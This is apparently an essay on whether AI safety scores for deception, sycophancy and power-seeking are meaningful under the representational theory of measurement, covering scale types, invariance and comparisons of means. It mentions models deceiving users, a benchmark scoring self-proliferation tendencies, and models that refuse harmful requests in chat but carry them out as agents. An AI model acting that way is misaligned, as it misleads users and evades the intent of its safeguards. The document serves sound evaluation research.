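# Do AI Safety Scores Measure Anything? Deception, Sycophancy and Power-Seeking Metrics under the Representational Theory of Measurement

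## What it takes for a number to measure something

Developers of AI systems and outside testers publish scores for how often a language model deceives people, how readily it tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), and whether it seeks more power or resources than its task needs. The representational theory of measurement is a philosophical and mathematical account of when numbers like these carry information about the things they describe. On this account, to measure is to map observed relations among objects onto relations among numbers. For example, when one rod is longer than another, it is assigned a greater number as its length. Sums, differences and ratios of the numbers are informative about the objects only if they correspond to something observable.

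Here is an invented example of a common kind of claim: model A lies in 20% of tests and model B in 10%, so B is "half as deceptive". If both models took the same 100 tests, B did lie half as often on those tests. This compares two counts, and counting involves no arbitrary choice of unit or zero, as Suppes and Zinnes (1963) point out in *Basic Measurement Theory*. But going from those counts to how deceptive the models are needs a justification. The same step fails for temperature in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*: 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. The ratio between the models also changes if the tester uses odds instead of percentages. The same transcripts then give 0.25 for A (20 lies to 80 honest answers) and about 0.11 for B (10 to 90), so B's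 score is 44% of A's. More tests would not show which of the two ratios is the ratio of deceptiveness.

Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, illustrates the puzzle with a diamond and a piece of chalk. The chalk has 100 times the diamond's mass and one-tenth of its hardness. Both figures are correct on the usual scales, but the mass ratio depends on the objects alone, while the hardness ratio depends partly on a convention for assigning numbers.

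### Rods and minerals

Length is the model case. Take a set of straight rods. Anyone can put two of them side by side, flush at one end, and see which sticks out at the other. Anyone can also lay two end to end and compare the joined pair with a third. The set of rods together with these observable relations is an empirical relational structure. A structure-preserving map (a homomorphism, in the mathematical vocabulary) gives each rod $a$ a number $\phi(a)$ such that

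- $\phi(a) \ge \phi(b)$ exactly when $a$ is at least as long as $b$, and
- $\phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$, where $a \circ b$ is the two rods laid end to end.

Not every collection of objects admits such a map. Luce and Suppes set out the conditions in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Any two rods must be comparable, and the comparison must be transitive: if $a$ is at least as long as $b$, and $b$ as $c$, then $a$ is at least as long as $c$. The order and grouping in which rods are joined must not matter. Joining the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not change the result, and two equal rods end to end must be longer than one. Enough copies of a short rod must eventually match any long one. The set must also contain rods small enough to fit into the gaps between others. A representation theorem proves that such a map exists whenever axioms like these hold. Most of these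 axioms can be checked by experiment, although Luce and Suppes note that the condition about enough copies is not directly testable.

The theorem corresponds to the way people measure length with a ruler. To measure a rod, a person can lay identical one-millimetre rods end to end beside it and count them. If the rod extends past the end of the 480th copy but not the 481st, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres. Using shorter copies narrows that range.

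A uniqueness theorem then establishes how much two equally good assignments can differ. For rods, they can differ only by a constant factor, which is the choice of unit. Squaring each length would preserve the order of the rods but not addition, since two rods of length 1 would join into a rod numbered 4. Converting inches to centimetres changes every number but preserves every ratio. "Twice as long" therefore describes a physical fact, that two copies of the shorter rod laid end to end match the longer one.

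Geologists traditionally test mineral hardness by seeing which minerals scratch which, and the Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 to 10 accordingly. The tests put minerals in order, but there is no way to join two minerals into a thing whose hardness is the sum of theirs. A representation theorem still holds if the scratching comparisons are transitive and cover every pair, but the uniqueness theorem allows any renumbering that keeps the order. If diamond were numbered 50 instead of 10, the softest mineral's number would drop from a tenth of diamond's to a fiftieth, and every scratch test would still come out the same.

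The scratch test does not give ratios of hardness, but other procedures, such as those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Some procedure may likewise turn out to give ratios of deceptiveness, even though we lack a suitable comparison today.

The axioms can also fail in ordinary cases. Suppose rods $b$ and $c$ look equal, $c$ and $d$ look equal, and $b$ is visibly longer than $d$. No assignment of numbers can reproduce these comparisons, because equality among numbers is transitive. Comparisons of AI models on small samples have the same problem when A's score is within error of B's and B's is within error of C's, but A's and C's clearly differ.

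The representational theory is usually traced to Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked in an 1887 essay under what conditions numbers can express relations among real objects. In 1901 Otto Hölder proved, from seven axioms, that a structure with an ordering and a combining operation can match the positive real numbers. Norman Campbell, in 1920, made physical addition the mark of the best kind of measurement. This caused trouble in psychology, where nobody knew how to add one sensation to another, and a British committee that included Campbell debated for seven years whether human sensation is measurable at all. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered with a much broader definition of measurement, the assignment of numerals according to rules, and classified scales as nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio by the transformations they allow. According to Diez, Stevens's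 work and that of Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell each had what the other lacked, and Patrick Suppes combined them in 1951. The standard treatise, the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, followed in 1971. Joel Michell's *The origins of the representational theory of measurement* (1993) disputes the beginning of this history, placing Helmholtz and Hölder closer to the older, classical conception of measurement and naming Bertrand Russell as the first explicit representationalist.

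### Four kinds of safety score

The numbers in safety reports are mostly of four kinds. One is a rate, the share of test cases in which a person or program judged that the behaviour occurred. Rates are the usual way to score tendencies such as sycophancy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that they reduce behaviour to a single figure that depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark.

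A judge model is a second language model that reads a transcript and grades it, for example giving it 7 out of 10 for manipulativeness. There is no obvious reason why the step from 5 to 6 on this scale should be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Questionnaires that ask people to rate how strongly they agree with a statement from 1 to 7 have the same problem.

Latent-trait estimates come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain each pass or fail by a trait of the test-taker and properties of the test item. The score is an estimated position on a scale for that trait, which nobody observes directly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fit such a model to tendencies such as risk aversion. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) acknowledges that the choice of scale for a latent factor is arbitrary and that specialists disagree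 about whether intervals or ratios on it are meaningful.

A composite merges several scores into one. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of unsafe tendencies in models that act through tools, has a score for each domain and an overall score for each model. The models scored consistently higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in other domains, so any overall score depends on how much weight those two domains get. In practice, one kind of score can also be built from another, as when a judge model's yes-or-no verdicts become a rate and that rate becomes part of a composite.

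### What the score is a score of

Testers offer all of these as measures of propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than its capability to do so. Roughly, a system has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to guide someone towards a bioweapon but refrains.

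The distinction is easy to miss with lying. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk report that treats propensities under a separate heading, defines lapses of honesty as outputs that contradict the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it stored in its weights during training. By that definition, a false answer given in ignorance is not a lie. A tester who marks every false statement as deception will make a less knowledgeable model look more deceptive simply because it knows less.

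There is some evidence that the two properties vary separately. *PropensityBench* found that its overall score was largely unrelated to LMArena Elo, a widely used rating of general language ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had a very high rating but a lower propensity for unsafe behaviour than most of the models rated above it. This is evidence against using general capability as a proxy for safety. But a general rating is only a rough measure of the ability to carry out a cyberattack, so the result does not show that a propensity score is independent of the specific capabilities its tests require.

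A tester also needs to specify the object being measured. That object is a model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions), its tools and its sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks its words). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect evidence on how much this configuration matters. In one experiment, a simple scaffold, the software that structures a model's reasoning and connects it to the world, raised success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In others, models that usually refused harmful requests in plain conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. The two authors call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish how large the gap usually is. But it is enough to show that scores can change with the configuration, which makes the configuration part of what the tester measures. A rate from a chat window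 therefore describes a different object from the agent that a customer deploys.

Even a fixed configuration gives different answers on different runs. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating a system's performance on a task as a random variable, so that "at least as capable as" becomes a relation between distributions. Propensities can be treated the same way, though comparing distributions is more complicated than checking which of two rods is longer.

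These requirements are separate from reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is named after. If someone weighs minerals on a good balance and calls the result "hardness", the numbers are reliable and form a ratio scale, but they measure the wrong property. The Mohs scale is repeatable and does measure hardness, but the ratios between its numbers are meaningless. A safety score can likewise measure the wrong property, or measure the right one with numbers whose ratios mean nothing.

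Recent work on AI evaluation tends to concentrate on validity, with good reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaire-style tests lack validity, and that models' sensitivity to small changes of wording already threatens reliability, which validity requires. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats separately the question of whether differences between scores allow interpretable comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about comparing the success rates of attacks on models, places representational measurement at one end of a spectrum and "pragmatic" measurement at the other. Some critics doubt that psychological or behavioural scores belong at the representational end, but one has to know what that standard requires before deciding whether to apply it.

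### Four questions for any metric

Perrier proposes that every measurement claim about AI come with a declaration of the empirical system, the numerical system, the map between them and the allowed transformations. In a form that suits safety scores, this becomes four questions:

1. What are the objects? The answer should name a model version and its configuration.
2. What observable relation orders them? "The one with the higher score" will not do as an answer. Numbers are already in order, so the axioms would hold automatically, and nobody would have compared the score with anything except itself.
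3. Which axioms has anyone tested?
4. Which transformations of the numbers leave the representation intact?

The axioms need testing because they can fail. Perrier asks whether an ordering survives when one system surpasses another on some tasks and not on others, and an invented example shows how it might not. Suppose three models take three families of deception tests. On the first family their lie rates are 30% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C. On the second they are 10%, 30% and 20%, and on the third 20%, 10% and 30%. If "more deceptive" means "lies more often in most families", then A is more deceptive than B, B than C, and C than A. No set of numbers can represent that relation. All three models average 20%, so a table of averages would show a tie.

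The claim about the 20% and the 10% holds up poorly against these questions. It names two models but no configurations. Its only ordering comes from the rates themselves, so there are no axioms to test, and the choice between percentages and odds is a matter of habit. "B lied in half as many of these tests" is still true, because it is only a count. For "half as deceptive" to be true in the way that "half as long" is, somebody would have to find an operation on models or their behaviour that corresponds to laying rods end to end, or a method that doesn't need one. Luce and John Tukey published such a method, additive conjoint measurement, in 1964. It needs only the ordering of the joint effects of two factors.

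## Scale types and the theorems behind them

Additive conjoint measurement is one of several ways to assign numbers to observations, and the others are simpler. They differ in what an observer must be able to do. An observer who can only tell which of two things has more of an attribute gets a weaker scale than one who can also compare the sizes of differences, or combine two things into a third.

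These are Stevens's four scale types, together with the absolute scale, which he recognised later:

| Scale type | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | $x \mapsto \alpha x + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
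| Ratio | $x \mapsto \alpha x$, with $\alpha > 0$ | length, mass |
| Absolute | none, except leaving every number as it is | the number of people in a room |

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, remark that Stevens offered no argument for why these types arise and not others. Representation and uniqueness theorems fill part of that gap by deriving a scale type from what people can observe. Suppes and Zinnes define a scale as an empirical relational structure, a numerical structure and the map between them. A column of scores from 0 to 100 therefore has no scale type until its publisher states which relation among models the numbers represent.

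### Order

The notation $a \succsim b$ means that $a$ has at least as much of the attribute as $b$, and $a \sim b$ means that both $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim a$. An ordinal scale needs only two of the conditions already given for rods. The relation must be transitive, and it must be complete, so that $a \succsim b$ or $b \succsim a$ for every pair.

If the set is also countable, meaning that its members can be put in a finite or endless list, then there is a function $\phi$ such that $a \succsim b$ exactly when $\phi(a) \ge \phi(b)$.

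Suppes and Zinnes prove this by building the function. They go down the list, giving the first item 0 and comparing each later item with those already numbered. An item that ties with one of them gets the same number. An item above them all gets a larger number than any so far, and one below them all gets a smaller number. Any other item lies between two neighbours and gets a fraction between theirs. A suitable number always exists, because only finitely many items have numbers at any stage and another fraction lies between any two fractions.

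For an uncountable set, one too large to list, the function may not exist. The standard counterexample orders pairs of real numbers the way a dictionary orders words, by the first number and then, to break ties, by the second. The function would have to give each first number $x$ its own stretch of the number line, from the value of $(x, 0)$ to the value of $(x, 1)$. These stretches could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions. Transcripts do not raise this problem because they are finite strings of text, and the set of all such strings is countable.

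By the uniqueness theorem for ordinal scales, any strictly increasing function of $\phi$ represents the order equally well, and any two functions that represent the order are strictly increasing functions of each other.

For AI systems, paired comparisons could supply the relation. A person or a judge model reads two transcripts and picks the more deceptive one, or rates them equal. Whether these judgments are transitive is an empirical question. Twenty transcripts make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in about a quarter of the triples. Finding almost no cycles would therefore be evidence for an order.

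Even if the judge ranks transcripts consistently, the models may still have no consistent ranking. A rule such as "worse on most prompts" can produce the same kind of cycle among models as the three families of deception tests did.

Completeness can fail too. A judge may be unable to rank a flat lie about something trivial against a misleading half-truth about a medicine. The two need not be equally deceptive, because if they were, making the lie slightly worse would settle the ranking, and often it does not. A single score would impose a ranking that nobody observed. An incomplete but transitive relation can instead be represented by a family of functions, with $a \succsim b$ exactly when every function in the family gives $a$ at least as high a value as $b$. For example, a tester could call A at least as deceptive as B only if A lies at least as often in every category of tests. An accurate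 report would then give several numbers for each model and leave some pairs of models unranked.

### Thresholds and semiorders

Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to handle comparisons like those of the rods $b$, $c$ and $d$, where two differences too small to see add up to a visible one. In this setting $a \succ b$ means that $a$ noticeably exceeds $b$, and the axioms, in the simplified form that Suppes and Zinnes use, are:

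- Nothing noticeably exceeds itself.
- If $a \succ b$ and $c \succ d$, then $a \succ d$ or $c \succ b$.
- If $a \succ b$ and $b \succ c$, then every other item $d$ satisfies $a \succ d$ or $d \succ c$.

For a finite set, these axioms guarantee a function $\phi$ and a fixed threshold $\delta > 0$ such that $a \succ b$ exactly when $\phi(a) > \phi(b) + \delta$. With a threshold of 1, the three rods could be assigned 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Only the longest and the shortest differ by more than 1, which matches what people see.

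The numbers 1.1, 0.9 and 0 would also work. The numbers 0.2, 0.1 and 0 preserve the order but would not work, because the longest rod's number must exceed the shortest rod's by more than the threshold. The permissible transformations therefore depend on the pattern of noticeable differences, and Suppes and Zinnes report no simple solution to the uniqueness problem.

Sampling error creates a similar threshold when testers compare models. In an invented case, models A, B and C lie in 30%, 20% and 10% of 1,000 tests each, and model D lies in 2 of 10 tests. A's rate is clearly higher than B's, and B's is clearly higher than C's. But ten tests are too few to separate D from either A or C. This violates the last axiom, so no assignment of numbers with one fixed threshold fits all four models. More tests of D would solve the problem. A semiorder is therefore a reasonable model of a leaderboard where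 every system took about the same number of tests, but a poor model of a table that pools large and small studies.

### Ordered differences

An interval scale needs comparisons between gaps. Write $ab \succsim cd$ for "$a$ exceeds $b$ by at least as much as $c$ exceeds $d$". The axioms that Suppes and Zinnes give amount to the following:

- Comparisons of gaps are complete and transitive.
- Reversal: if $ab \succsim cd$, then $dc \succsim ba$.
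- Crossing: if $ab \succsim cd$, then $ac \succsim bd$.
- Midpoints: between any two items there is a third that is equally far from both.
- Trimming: if one gap is larger than another, it stays at least as large after some small cut.
- The Archimedean condition: enough copies of a small gap fill any large one.

Under these axioms there is a function $\phi$ such that $ab \succsim cd$ exactly when $\phi(a) - \phi(b) \ge \phi(c) - \phi(d)$. It is unique up to $\alpha\phi + \beta$ with $\alpha$ positive. These transformations preserve the order of the differences because $\beta$ cancels and $\alpha$ multiplies every difference by the same positive amount. No others do. Once we number two unequal items 0 and 1, the item midway between them must get ½, the items midway between those must get ¼ and ¾, and so on until every other item has only one possible number. The only free choices are therefore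 the zero and the unit. Suppes and Zinnes also show that no extra axiom about the same relation could remove this freedom, so comparisons of differences cannot determine ratios of the scores themselves.

A tester could ask judges whether transcript $a$ exceeds $b$ in deceptiveness by more than $c$ exceeds $d$. People and judge models will answer, but their answers may not satisfy the axioms. Suppes and Zinnes describe another method, for human choices, that relies on judges answering inconsistently. The tester repeats each paired comparison many times and takes the gap between $a$ and $b$ to be larger than the gap between $c$ and $d$ if judges pick $a$ over $b$ more often than $c$ over $d$. This fails if the judge gives the same answer every time a comparison is repeated, because every frequency is then 0% or 100%.

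The crossing axiom is a severe test of this method. Suppose judges pick A over B as more deceptive 60% of the time and C over D 70% of the time, so the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to each gives the gaps from A to C and from B to D, so judges should pick A over C less often than B over D. If they pick A over C 85% of the time and B over D only 80%, no interval scale fits. This could happen if A and C lie about the same subjects, which makes them easy to compare, while B and D lie about different ones.

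The midpoint axiom requires infinitely many items, except in trivial cases. For a finite set, Suppes and Zinnes replace it and the two axioms after it with a requirement that every item exceed the next one down by the same amount. They suggest building a standard set of tones this way, then locating any other tone between two neighbours in the set. A tester could build a similar ladder of transcripts, each more manipulative than the last by the same amount. The tester would need to check the ladder, for example by asking judges whether the gap between rungs 1 and 3 equals the gap between rungs 3 and 5.

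Without such checks, equal steps are only an assumption. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, built a scale of sensation in 1860 by counting just noticeable differences and treating them as equal. Luce and Suppes deny that this was representational measurement, because he gave no empirical justification for treating them as equal. Anyone who treats a judge model's ten grades as equally spaced makes a similar assumption.

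Most real data are finite and have no equal spacing. Dana Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of gap comparisons that numbers can represent. A tester can still check whether numbers can represent any particular set, because each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown scores. Rizza (2025) explains in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* that an algorithm can then find a solution, if there is one, without any representation theorem.

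### Joining things together

Ratio scales traditionally come from concatenation, the joining of two objects into a third that also has the attribute. Hölder's theorem is the classical result. In modern form, its axioms put into symbols the conditions already described for rods:

- The order $\succsim$ is complete and transitive.
- The order and grouping of joined objects do not matter: $a \circ b \sim b \circ a$ and $(a \circ b) \circ c \sim a \circ (b \circ c)$.
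- Monotonicity: $a \succsim b$ exactly when $a \circ c \succsim b \circ c$.
- Positivity: $a \circ b \succ a$.
- Solvability: if $a \succ b$, there is some $c$ with $a \succ b \circ c$.
- The Archimedean condition: for any $a$ and $b$, enough copies of $a$ joined together exceed $b$.

Narens and Luce point out that all the axioms except solvability must hold if an additive representation exists. Solvability only limits the theorem to sets that are rich enough for the proof.

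The proof rests on standard sequences, which are chains of equal units. We choose a unit $u$ and write $nu$ for $n$ copies of it joined together. To measure $a$, we join $n$ copies of $a$ and find the whole number $m$ for which the result is at least as long as $mu$ but shorter than $(m+1)u$. The Archimedean condition guarantees that such an $m$ exists. If ten copies of a rod reach past 27 units but not 28, the rod is between 2.7 and 2.8 units long. As $n$ grows, $m/n$ approaches a limit, which is $\phi(a)$.

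The function $\phi$ is additive. If $n$ copies of $a$ contain $m$ whole units and $n$ copies of $b$ contain $k$, then $n$ copies of $a \circ b$ contain at least $m + k$ units and fewer than $m + k + 2$. After division by $n$, the uncertainty of two units goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $\phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$. The function also preserves the order. If $a \succ b$, then by solvability there is an object $c$ that can be added to $b without exceeding $a$, and since $c$ has a positive value, $\phi(a) > \phi(b)$. Any other additive function that preserves the order must give $a$ the same ratio to $u$, because the same counts $m$ and $n$ bound it. Only the number assigned to $u$ can be chosen freely, so the scale is a ratio scale.

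Joining need not be spatial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that electrical resistance has this structure when the objects are resistors and joining means connecting them in series. Later versions of the theorem also allow for pairs of objects that can't be joined, such as rods too long to lay on any platform, so a limit on the length of transcripts would not prevent us from treating them as objects that can be joined.

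But deceptiveness does not behave like length when transcripts are joined. A lie followed by a full confession is less deceptive than the lie alone, which violates positivity. Order also matters, because a confession before the lie has a different effect from one after it. Joining models has similar problems. If one model edits another's draft, the editor may remove the first model's lies or add its own. Counts of incidents add up over periods of use, but there is no known comparable operation on the underlying propensity.

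Some operations average quantities instead of adding them. Two gases mixed in fixed proportions reach a temperature between their original temperatures, and in 1959 J. Pfanzagl gave axioms under which such mixing yields a weighted mean. A service that sends half its requests to model A and half to model B is a mixture of this sort. Narens and Luce treat expected-utility theory as a close relative of Pfanzagl's work, and it could provide an interval scale if reviewers could consistently say which of two such services they would rather release. But the scale would measure the reviewers' preferences, and they might favour A over B for reasons unrelated to deception.

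Stevens tried to obtain ratios more directly through magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to how loud sounds seem to them. The results are quite regular, but Narens and Luce find it extremely difficult to defend his assumption that the method produces a ratio scale, because a defense requires explicit axioms and he had none. When a judge model rates one transcript "twice as manipulative" as another, its output is also a magnitude estimate.

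### Counts

Counting involves even less choice than measuring length. Luce and Suppes consider a finite set of objects that all balance one another on a pair of scales. The weight of a collection $S$ is then $\alpha$ times the number of objects in it, for any positive $\alpha$, which gives a ratio scale. In counting, one object always counts as 1, so the only permissible transformation leaves the number unchanged.

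Probability is on an absolute scale for a different reason. Probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, much as lengths do, but additivity alone would leave the unit arbitrary. Luce and Suppes fix the unit with the relation of independence, under which the probability of two events together is the product of their probabilities. A certain event is independent of itself, so its probability $p$ satisfies $p = p^2$. Since $p$ is not 0, it must be 1.

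Counts are easy to obtain, and AI testing has many of them, such as the number of transcripts that a judge flags. Suppes and Zinnes observe that any instrument with a dial becomes a counting device if its owner claims only to count the marks to the left of the pointer. The claim is logically sound, but it doesn't show that the count is useful. For Suppes and Zinnes, a count is useful for prediction, as when the number of correct answers on a mental test predicts success in college. By the same reasoning, "the model failed 14 deception tests" needs no representation theorem, and the count's value depends on whether it predicts what the model does elsewhere.

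### Between ordinal and interval

Finite data often support a scale stronger than ordinal but weaker than interval. Suppes and Zinnes, who call such scales hyperordinal, give the example of changing the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15. The change preserves the order of all the gaps, but it is not of the form $\alpha x + \beta$. If only the order of the gaps has been observed, both sets of numbers are correct.

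*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that researchers are often in such a position and that the usual choice between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. For instance, a researcher may know that the steps of a scale are unequal but that none is three or more times as large as another. If this were known of a judge model's grades, it would show that a change from 3 to 7 is larger than a change from 7 to 8, because each of the four steps from 3 to 7 would be more than a third as large as the step from 7 to 8. An ordinal scale would not support that conclusion. The researcher still needs evidence for the limit of three, which could come from direct comparisons of the gaps between grades.

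### Why there are so few types

There could in principle be endlessly many scale types, and Louis Narens and Theodore Alper explained in the 1980s why science uses so few. They classified scales by the symmetries of the thing measured. If every rod were replaced with one twice as long, every comparison and every joining of rods would come out as before, so the replacement is a symmetry of length.

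Two numbers describe how much symmetry a structure has. Homogeneity is the largest $m$ such that, for any two sets of $m$ items, some symmetry carries the first set to the second in the same order. Uniqueness is the smallest $n$ such that a symmetry that fixes any $n$ items must fix every item. Length scores 1 on both, because a symmetry can carry any rod to any other, and where it sends one rod determines where it sends the rest. Interval scales score 2 on both. For the real line with only its order, neither number is finite, because a symmetry can fix any finite set of points and still stretch the line between them.

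Narens obtained the main results in 1981, and Alper completed the classification in *A classification of all order-preserving homeomorphism groups of the reals* (1987). The classification covers structures ordered like the real numbers, with homogeneity of at least 1 and finite uniqueness. Only three combinations of homogeneity and uniqueness are possible. (1, 1) gives a ratio scale, (2, 2) gives an interval scale, and (1, 2) gives a scale whose zero is free but whose unit can change only by powers of a fixed number, for example by repeated doubling or halving. As Rizza puts it, the free choices correspond intuitively to an origin and a unit, and there are never more than two.

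The theorem is of limited use for safety scores because it assumes homogeneity, meaning that no item stands out from the others. Narens and Luce give probability as an example where this fails: the certain event is at least as likely as every other event, which is not true of an impossible event. A scale of deceptiveness that includes a system that never deceives also fails the assumption, since no symmetry could map that system to a more deceptive one. Length does not have this problem because no rod has zero length. Alper found that any finite degree of uniqueness can occur without homogeneity. The theorem's restriction on scale types also depends on using all the real numbers. Rizza cites a 1989 theorem by Peter Cameron showing that the fractions alone allow many more types, and the rate from any finite test is a fraction.

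Rizza and Larroulet Philippi disagree about what follows for researchers. Larroulet Philippi proposes, among other possibilities, a scale that permits every increasing function whose slope never increases. These functions include the square root but not its inverse, squaring, so they do not form a group and the scale falls outside the classification. Larroulet Philippi takes this as a reason to describe scales in terms of researchers' beliefs instead of representation theorems. Rizza replies that the classification rules nothing out, because it follows from modelling choices that a researcher can drop without leaving measurement theory. Rizza seems right on this point, since a tester whose score fits none of Stevens's types can still state which relation the score mirrors and work out which transformations preserve that relation.

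## Which statements about scores are meaningful

A statement about scores is meaningful if its truth does not change under any permissible transformation, which is one that preserves the observed relation. In symbols, a statement $S$ about an assignment of numbers $\phi$ is meaningful when $S(\phi)$ and $S(f(\phi))$ are both true or both false for every permissible $f$.

By this test, "twice as long" is meaningful for rods, but "twice as hot" is not for temperatures in degrees Celsius. A meaningful statement can still be false or trivial. The test only rules out claims whose truth depends on which of several equally good sets of numbers someone chose.

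Suppose a judge model grades transcripts for deceptiveness from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most deceptive. The table shows which claims about the grades would be meaningful on each scale type. Lowercase letters stand for transcripts and capital letters for models.

| Claim | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ have the same grade | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
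| $a$ has a higher grade than $b$ | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A has a higher median grade than B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The gap from $a$ to $b$ is larger than the gap from $c$ to $d$ | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A has a higher mean grade than B | no | only in special cases | yes | yes | yes |
| $a$ has twice the grade of $b$ | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| $a$ has a grade of exactly 7 | no | no | no | no | yes |

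With an even number of transcripts, people usually compute the median by averaging the two middle grades, which makes the result depend on the spacing between grades. Taking the lower of the two grades avoids this.

Means can be compared on an interval scale because replacing every grade $x$ with $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha > 0$, changes a mean of $m$ to $\alpha m + \beta$, so the higher mean stays higher. Ratios and percentage reductions are not meaningful because they depend on where the numbering starts, which is arbitrary. If training lowers a model's mean grade from 3 to 2 on a scale numbered from 1 to 10, the grade falls by a third. If the same ten grades are numbered from 0 to 9, it falls from 2 to 1, or by half. "Training halved its sycophancy" is therefore not a meaningful claim about mean grades, even if the grades are equally spaced.

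### How two means can change places

Comparisons of means can depend on the assumption that grades are equally spaced. Suppose the judge grades three transcripts from each of two models. Model A gets 4, 4 and 4, and model B gets 1, 1 and 9. A's mean is 4 and B's is about 3.67, so A looks more deceptive.

If only the order of the grades reflects anything observed, we can relabel them in any way that keeps the order. For example, we can change 4 to 3 and leave 1 and 9 as they are. (The old 3, which no transcript received, can become 2.5 to keep all ten grades in order.) A's mean is now 3 while B's is still 3.67, so B looks more deceptive, even though the transcripts and the judge's ranking of them haven't changed.

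If the labels 1 and 9 stay fixed and the grade of 4 is relabelled $x$, A's mean is $x$ and B's is $11/3$. A therefore has the higher mean when $x > 11/3$, that is, when the distance from grade 1 to grade 4 is more than a third of the distance from grade 1 to grade 9. With equal steps between grades, that fraction is three-eighths, slightly more than a third.

So "A is more deceptive on average" depends on an unstated assumption about the relative sizes of two differences. If a 1 is an honest answer, a 4 is a misleading omission and a 9 is fabricated evidence, the statement needs evidence that the omission is more than a third as far from honesty as the fabrication is. That may be true, but the judge's score of 4 is not evidence for it.

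Other summaries of the same six grades avoid the problem. A's median is higher than B's under every relabelling, so A's typical transcript is worse. The share of transcripts graded 6 or more is zero for A and a third for B under every relabelling, provided the cut-off moves with the labels. Both statements are meaningful on an ordinal scale, and they favour different models because they describe different things. The invariance test doesn't determine which matters more, but a tester worried about rare but serious deception would have reason to prefer the share of high grades.

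### When the order of means is safe

Some comparisons of means hold even on an ordinal scale. Suppose model C receives the grades 1, 4 and 9, while B has 1, 1 and 9 as before. When each model's grades are sorted from lowest to highest, C's grade is never lower than B's at the same position and is higher at one. C therefore has the higher mean under any relabelling that preserves the order of the grades.

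In general, when two models have different grade distributions, the order of their mean grades stays the same under every increasing relabelling of the grades exactly when one distribution stochastically dominates the other. Let $P_C(k)$ be the share of C's transcripts with grade $k$ or higher, and $P_B(k)$ the same for B. C's distribution dominates B's if $P_C(k) \ge P_B(k)$ for every $k$, with strict inequality for at least one $k$.

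The proof needs only one formula. Under an increasing relabelling $f$, every transcript gets at least $f(1)$, plus one step for each grade that it climbs. The mean for C is therefore

$$f(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{10} \bigl[f(k) - f(k-1)\bigr]\, P_C(k).$$

Subtracting the same formula for B gives the difference between the means:

$$\sum_{k=2}^{10} \bigl[f(k) - f(k-1)\bigr]\,\bigl[P_C(k) - P_B(k)\bigr].$$

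Every step $f(k) - f(k-1)$ is positive. If C dominates B, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so C has the higher mean under every relabelling. If neither dominates, C is ahead at some grade and behind at another. A relabelling can then give either C or B the higher mean by making the step very large at a grade where that one is ahead.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. All of A's transcripts have a grade of at least 4, compared with a third of B's, but a third of B's have a grade of at least 5 and none of A's do.

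Checking for dominance takes nine comparisons, one for each grade from 2 to 10. These can be made from a table of how often each grade occurred, but not from the two means alone. With real samples, each share also has a sampling error, which matters most at the highest grades, where there may be only a few transcripts.

Without dominance, partial knowledge of the spacing can sometimes determine which mean is higher. Larroulet Philippi discusses one example, limits on how unequal the steps can be. A keeps a higher mean than B if the three steps from 1 to 4 add up to more than half the total of the five steps from 4 to 9. To guarantee that, the limit would have to be very tight, with every step less than 1.2 times as large as any other.

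A tester could instead pick one transcript from each model at random and compare their grades. A's transcript has the higher grade in six of the nine possible pairs with B's, and no relabelling changes that. But this comparison can produce a cycle, just as "lies more often in most families" did. Suppose D has grades 2, 4 and 9, E has 1, 6 and 8, and F has 3, 5 and 7. Then D's transcript has the higher grade in five of the nine pairs with E's, E's in five of the nine with F's, and F's in five of the nine with D's.

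### Grades in behavioural audits

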